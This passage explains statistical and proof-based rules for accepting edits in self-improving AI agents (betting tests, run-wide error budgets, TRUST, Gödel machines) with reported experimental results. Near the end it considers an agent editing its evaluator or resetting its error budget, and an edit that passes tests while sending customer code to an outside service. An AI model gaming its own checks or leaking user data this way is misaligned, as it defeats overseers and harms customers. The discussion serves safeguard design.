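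Schmidhuber and his coauthors tested the algorithm on an agent that searched for programs leading to up to seven goals in a maze. Whenever the agent found a goal, it raised the probabilities of the instructions that had worked. In one setup, 63 of these changes were still in force at the end with the algorithm, compared with 996 without it, and the total search took 0.87 million steps instead of 1.82 million. In another setup, 61 changes remained instead of 377, and the search took 1.05 million steps instead of 1.67 million.

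Undoing changes helped most after the agent found the fifth goal. Its probabilities had shifted so far towards the shortest program for that goal that the sixth became harder to find. When too much time passed without new reward, the algorithm undid some of the shifts, and the search sped up. The agent's changes were directed, and a maze gives a much clearer reward than most software work, so the experiment doesn't show how well the algorithm would filter random edits to code.

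### Requiring evidence that luck would rarely produce

Under a statistical rule, the system keeps an edit only if the edited version beats the current one by a margin that chance alone would seldom produce. ZayxShawn's rule works like a betting game. The tester runs both versions on the same tasks and ignores any task on which both succeed or both fail. The tester starts with a balance of 1 and, for each remaining task, bets half the current balance on the edited version. A win multiplies the balance by 1.5, and a loss halves it. The system adopts the edit if the balance reaches 20.

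If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, each bet is at best fair, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. This limit holds even if the tester checks the stake after every task, so the tester can stop as soon as it reaches 20. Eight wins in a row are enough to bring the stake to 20, as are ten wins and one loss.

In the experiments with the harmful instruction, the strict rule adopted only the one real improvement in each run and needed about 18% fewer test runs than the greedy rule. When ZayxShawn made the instruction milder, though, the strict rule gained 14 percentage points and the greedy rule gained 18.

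Large bets make modest improvements hard to detect. If the tester bets half the stake each time, six wins and four losses multiply it by 0.71, so a candidate that wins 60% of the disagreements will usually fail no matter how many tasks it is tested on. With bets of a fifth of the stake, the same results would multiply it by 1.22, but a clearly better candidate would take longer to reach 20.

The 5% limit also applies to each candidate separately, so a system that tests 100 useless edits may adopt up to five on average.

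### An error budget for the whole run

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, set a limit on the chance of even one false acceptance in an entire run. The operator chooses a total error budget δ, such as 5%. In one version, the k-th test then gets the allowance

α(k) = δ / (k(k + 1)).

With a budget of 5%, the chance of accepting a useless edit is at most 2.5% on the first test, 0.83% on the second and 0.045% on the tenth. These limits never add up to more than 5%, however many tests the system runs.

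1. The system proposes edits and may screen them on development tasks.
2. It picks a candidate and freezes both versions, the score and the decision rule.
3. It sets aside the next allowance before seeing any new results.
4. It compares the versions on fresh evidence and adopts the candidate only if the evidence meets the required level.
5. It records the allowance as spent, even if the candidate fails.

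By the theorem, the probability of ever adopting an edit that is no better is at most δ if each test keeps its chance of error, given everything that happened before it, within its allowance. The proof relies on the chance of at least one error being no greater than the sum of the chances of each error, which holds even if the results of different tests aren't independent. With δ = 0.05, if the score and the tasks stay the same, there is at least a 95% chance that every edit the system adopts improves its true average score. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the system will adopt any edits.

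Wu's team tested this on a program that estimates integrals by dividing each one into intervals. The program could use any of seven interval counts from 8 to 64, and each proposal moved the setting one or two places at random. The score was the share of 36 problems that the program solved to within a given error. The results below come from 2,000 runs of 40 rounds each, with an allowed error of 10⁻³, the looser of two tolerances.

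| Rule | Runs with at least one false acceptance | Final score | Paired tests per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt if better on 8 screening tests | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Also confirm each edit, at a 5% error rate per edit | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Also confirm each edit, with a 5% budget for the run | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| Reject everything | 0% | 47.2% | 0 |

In most runs with random proposals and eight quick tests, the program adopted at least one change that made it worse. Yet the final score was less than two points below that of the stricter rules, which used eight to nine times as many tests. One likely reason is that there were only seven settings, so a later proposal could easily move the program off a bad one. In a large codebase, a random edit would rarely reverse an earlier mistake.

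The budget for the whole run also had no practical advantage here over a separate 5% limit for each edit. At the tighter tolerance of 10⁻⁴, even screening alone made no false acceptances. All three rules that could adopt edits reached 61.0%, so the extra tests brought no improvement.

The difference was clearer in a simulation with beneficial, useless and harmful edits, where the budget cut the share of runs with a false acceptance from 3.4–4.0% to 0.2% or less. But almost all the errors it prevented involved edits that had no effect, and runs with the budget used more tests and ended with lower scores. In one setting, they adopted 5.03 beneficial edits on average, compared with 5.36 under the separate limits.

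### How many tests a small gain needs

A strict rule can detect small improvements only if it has many tests. For one of their procedures, Wu and colleagues calculate that a fixed number of paired tests n is enough if

n > (2/μ²) × (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))².

Here μ is the true gain, α is the allowed chance of a false acceptance, and β is the chance of missing the improvement. Each observation is a difference in score, which lies between −1 and 1.

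An edit that raises the success rate by two percentage points needs about 45,000 paired tests, given a 5% chance of false acceptance and an 80% chance of detecting the gain. Here μ = 0.02, α = 0.05 and β = 0.2, so the two square roots are about 1.73 and 1.27, and the square of their sum is about 9, which is multiplied by 2/μ² = 5,000. A ten-point gain needs about 1,800 tests, because the number is inversely proportional to the square of the gain. If the two-point edit is the tenth edit evaluated under the shared budget, its smaller allowance for false acceptance raises the requirement to about 82,000.

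These numbers are sufficient for this procedure, but other tests can need fewer tasks. If the candidate alone succeeds on 6% of tasks, the incumbent alone succeeds on 4%, and the two get the same result on the rest, a standard test that uses only the differing results needs roughly 1,500 tasks in total. That is far fewer than this procedure needs, but still far more than the 60 tasks the *Darwin Gödel Machine* used to test most of its working agents.

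Some systems can be tested on many examples quickly. Wu's team ran confirmation tests on two changes to an image classifier, using 25,000 paired comparisons for each, which took about half a minute per change. The first change had gained 11.7 points in development and gained 11.9 in confirmation, so the system adopted it. The second had gained 0.43 points in development, but in confirmation it won 401 of the comparisons where the two versions disagreed and lost 405, so the system kept the existing version.

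If a coding agent spends five minutes on each task, running both versions 45,000 times each would take more than ten months on one machine. An entire search by Darzi and colleagues, described earlier, used at most 9,280 test runs.

### Limiting the share of bad edits

A system may tolerate a few bad edits if most of the edits it adopts are good. In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) propose a rule called TRUST that limits the expected share of accepted edits that cause an unacceptable loss. The operator sets both the limit and the size of loss that counts as unacceptable.

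TRUST also uses a betting test, but its threshold depends on how many edits the system has already adopted. In the simplest case, with a limit of 30% and 30 rounds, the allowance is 1% until the system adopts an edit, so the evidence has to reach 100. After four adoptions, the allowance is 5% and the evidence only has to reach 20, because one more error would make up a smaller share of the adopted edits. A language model can shift some of the allowance to the more promising edits before testing, and the guarantee holds even if the model judges them badly.

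Gao's team compared several rules on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several articles; DROP, which combines reading with arithmetic; and APPS, a set of programming problems. The agents used DeepSeek-V4-Flash or Qwen-3.8-Flash and could change their prompts, memory and workflow. Each rule had 30 rounds and 200 validation examples, and the team repeated each run five times. They measured the final gains below, in percentage points, on another 300 examples.

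| Benchmark and model | Greedy | ZayxShawn's rule | TRUST |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, DeepSeek | 7.9 | 10.2 | 11.6 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen | 20.7 | 26.4 | 27.7 |
| DROP, DeepSeek | 36.2 | 29.7 | 31.5 |
| DROP, Qwen | 15.2 | 13.2 | 17.2 |
| APPS, DeepSeek | 33.9 | 28.7 | 34.6 |
| APPS, Qwen | 28.0 | 26.2 | 26.5 |

On average, 45.59% of the edits the greedy rule accepted were no better than the version they replaced, compared with 2.78% for TRUST. The average gain differed much less, at 23.6 points for the greedy rule and 24.8 for TRUST, and the greedy rule did better in two of the six settings. TRUST had a clearer advantage in stability, as an agent's largest fall from an earlier high averaged less than 0.1 points, compared with 5.0 under the greedy rule.

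ZayxShawn's rule had an even lower false acceptance rate, about 1.1% on average, but its average gain was only 22.4 points. Two versions of Wu's rule, which limits the chance of any error in a run, together adopted three edits across all runs. The sample-size formula suggests this result, because 200 examples and a 5% allowance assure an 80% chance of detection only for gains of about 30 points or more.

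TRUST accepted only about 14% of the improving edits, while the greedy rule accepted about half. TRUST's good final scores suggest that many of the improvements it rejected were small or could be replaced by later proposals. With a random operator, the next improvement might be thousands of edits away, so rejecting one could be a much greater loss.

The formal guarantee is also weaker than the measured 2.78%. In these experiments, it allowed up to 30% of accepted edits, in expectation, to lower the score by ten points or more. Smaller losses didn't count, so ten edits that each lost one point could lower the score by ten points without breaking the rule. Wu's team cite earlier work on medical prediction software, where researchers call such a gradual decline "bio-creep".

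### Why reused tests mislead

Suppose 100 versions of an agent are equally good, each with a 50% chance of solving any task. On a set of 40 tasks, the best of them will score about 70% by luck. If the system keeps that version, its score on new tasks will still be about 50%.

Reusing the 40 tasks makes this worse, because each adopted edit becomes the starting point for the next. A directed editor can also read the failures and write instructions that suit those particular tasks. Selecting among enough random edits can have the same effect, even though none of them was designed to fit the tasks.

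A larger test set reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. The noise in a score falls with the square root of the number of tasks, while the number of comparisons keeps growing throughout the run. Using new tasks for every round would solve the problem, but someone would have to write them and their answers.

TRUST requires more evidence when a test is likely to reuse tasks from earlier rounds. When the researchers turned this correction off, 23.3% of the edits accepted on HotpotQA with the DeepSeek model were not improvements, compared with 10% at the correction's usual strength and none at three times that strength. Gao and colleagues' guarantee holds only if the correction is strong enough, and they don't have a way to work out the right strength from the data.

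Wu's team froze each candidate, then tested it on new random samples of tasks from a large fixed pool. This gives a valid test of the candidate's average score on that pool, even if some tasks come up again. It can't show that the agent would do equally well on tasks from outside the pool.

Darzi's team chose agents based on 48 or 64 tasks, then tested the final ones on 100 or 145 others. These held-back tasks gave a fairer measure of the result, but they couldn't correct a bad choice made earlier in the search. To do that, a system has to use hidden tests when it decides whether to keep an edit, as the AIDE² system does.

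### Requiring a proof

The Gödel machine, described in *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003), has the strictest rule. It rewrites its code only after proving that doing so now has a higher expected utility than leaving the code as it is. To find such a proof, it starts with axioms about its hardware, its own code, its environment and the utility it should maximise, then searches through possible rewrites and proofs together.

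The Gödel machine must prove that a rewrite is better than leaving the code as it is, which includes continuing to search for better rewrites. Schmidhuber proves that any rewrite meeting this condition is the best choice available, given the axioms and the initial search method. A greedy system might accept a small improvement that blocks a larger one, but the Gödel machine would first have to prove that waiting wasn't worthwhile.

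The machine can rewrite any part of its code, including the part that searches for proofs, because the existing version must first prove that the rewrite is useful. Wu's system, by contrast, cannot change its tests or decision rule.

The Gödel machine has to ignore any improvement it can't prove. Some true statements have no proof in a given formal system, and others have proofs too long to find in the time available. To prove that a new prompt would help an agent fix more bugs, the machine would need axioms describing the language model and the bugs that people will report. The proof can be about probabilities, so uncertainty alone doesn't rule it out, but nobody has usable axioms of this kind.

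*Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2013) notes that the Gödel machine, which keeps only edits it can prove are improvements, had yet to be implemented, and proposes judging edits by their observed effects instead. *Darwin Gödel Machine* later made a similar choice. In the base-rate formula, requiring a proof reduces f, the chance of keeping a bad edit, to zero if the axioms are right, but for changes to a modern agent, s, the chance of keeping a good edit, may be close to zero too.

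Proof is more practical for narrow claims, for example that changing `b > m` to `b >= m` in `largest` never affects the answer. Such a proof could justify simplifying a function or making it faster, but most changes to an agent are meant to alter its behaviour.

### Practices that any rule depends on

An agent should try each edit on a separate copy that has its own files and accounts. The trial can still miss problems that appear only in normal use, such as slow responses when thousands of people use the agent at once.

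Keeping every old version makes rollback possible. According to Ren and colleagues, changes to the scaffold are usually quicker to make and easier to reverse than changes to a model's weights. But rollback depends on somebody noticing the fault, and it can't recover the computing time spent on a bad line of edits.

Fresh hidden tests catch edits that succeeded by luck or by fitting the old tasks, but an edit that exploits a weakness shared by the old and new tests will still pass. The tests also become less hidden with use, because each decision to accept or reject an edit reveals a little about them.

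The agent shouldn't be able to edit the evaluator, the hidden tests, the code that makes the decision or the record of the error budget. An agent that could reset that record would get a new 5% allowance each time, and after 20 resets the chance of at least one false acceptance could be about 64%. Protecting a weak test, such as the exit-code checks that GenProg's patches passed, doesn't make it stronger.

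None of these practices detects a harm that the score doesn't measure. Suppose an edit helps a coding agent solve two percentage points more tasks by sending each customer's code to an outside service for checking. The edit would work well in a separate copy with access to the same service, and it would do as well on hidden tests as on the old ones. After 45,000 paired tests, there could be strong evidence that the gain was real, and the system would adopt the edit.

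Designers can measure other things too, such as cost, speed and access to outside networks, and reject an edit that fails on any of them. They can also block some actions regardless of the score. Both methods cover only the harms that someone anticipated.

A person who read the edit might notice the outside service within minutes. How practical this review is depends on how often the proposed edits are improvements. If the test passes 90% of improvements and 5% of other edits, and 1 proposed edit in 5 is an improvement, a reviewer reads one or two accepted edits for each real improvement. If only 1 in 1,000 is an improvement, the reviewer reads more than 50.
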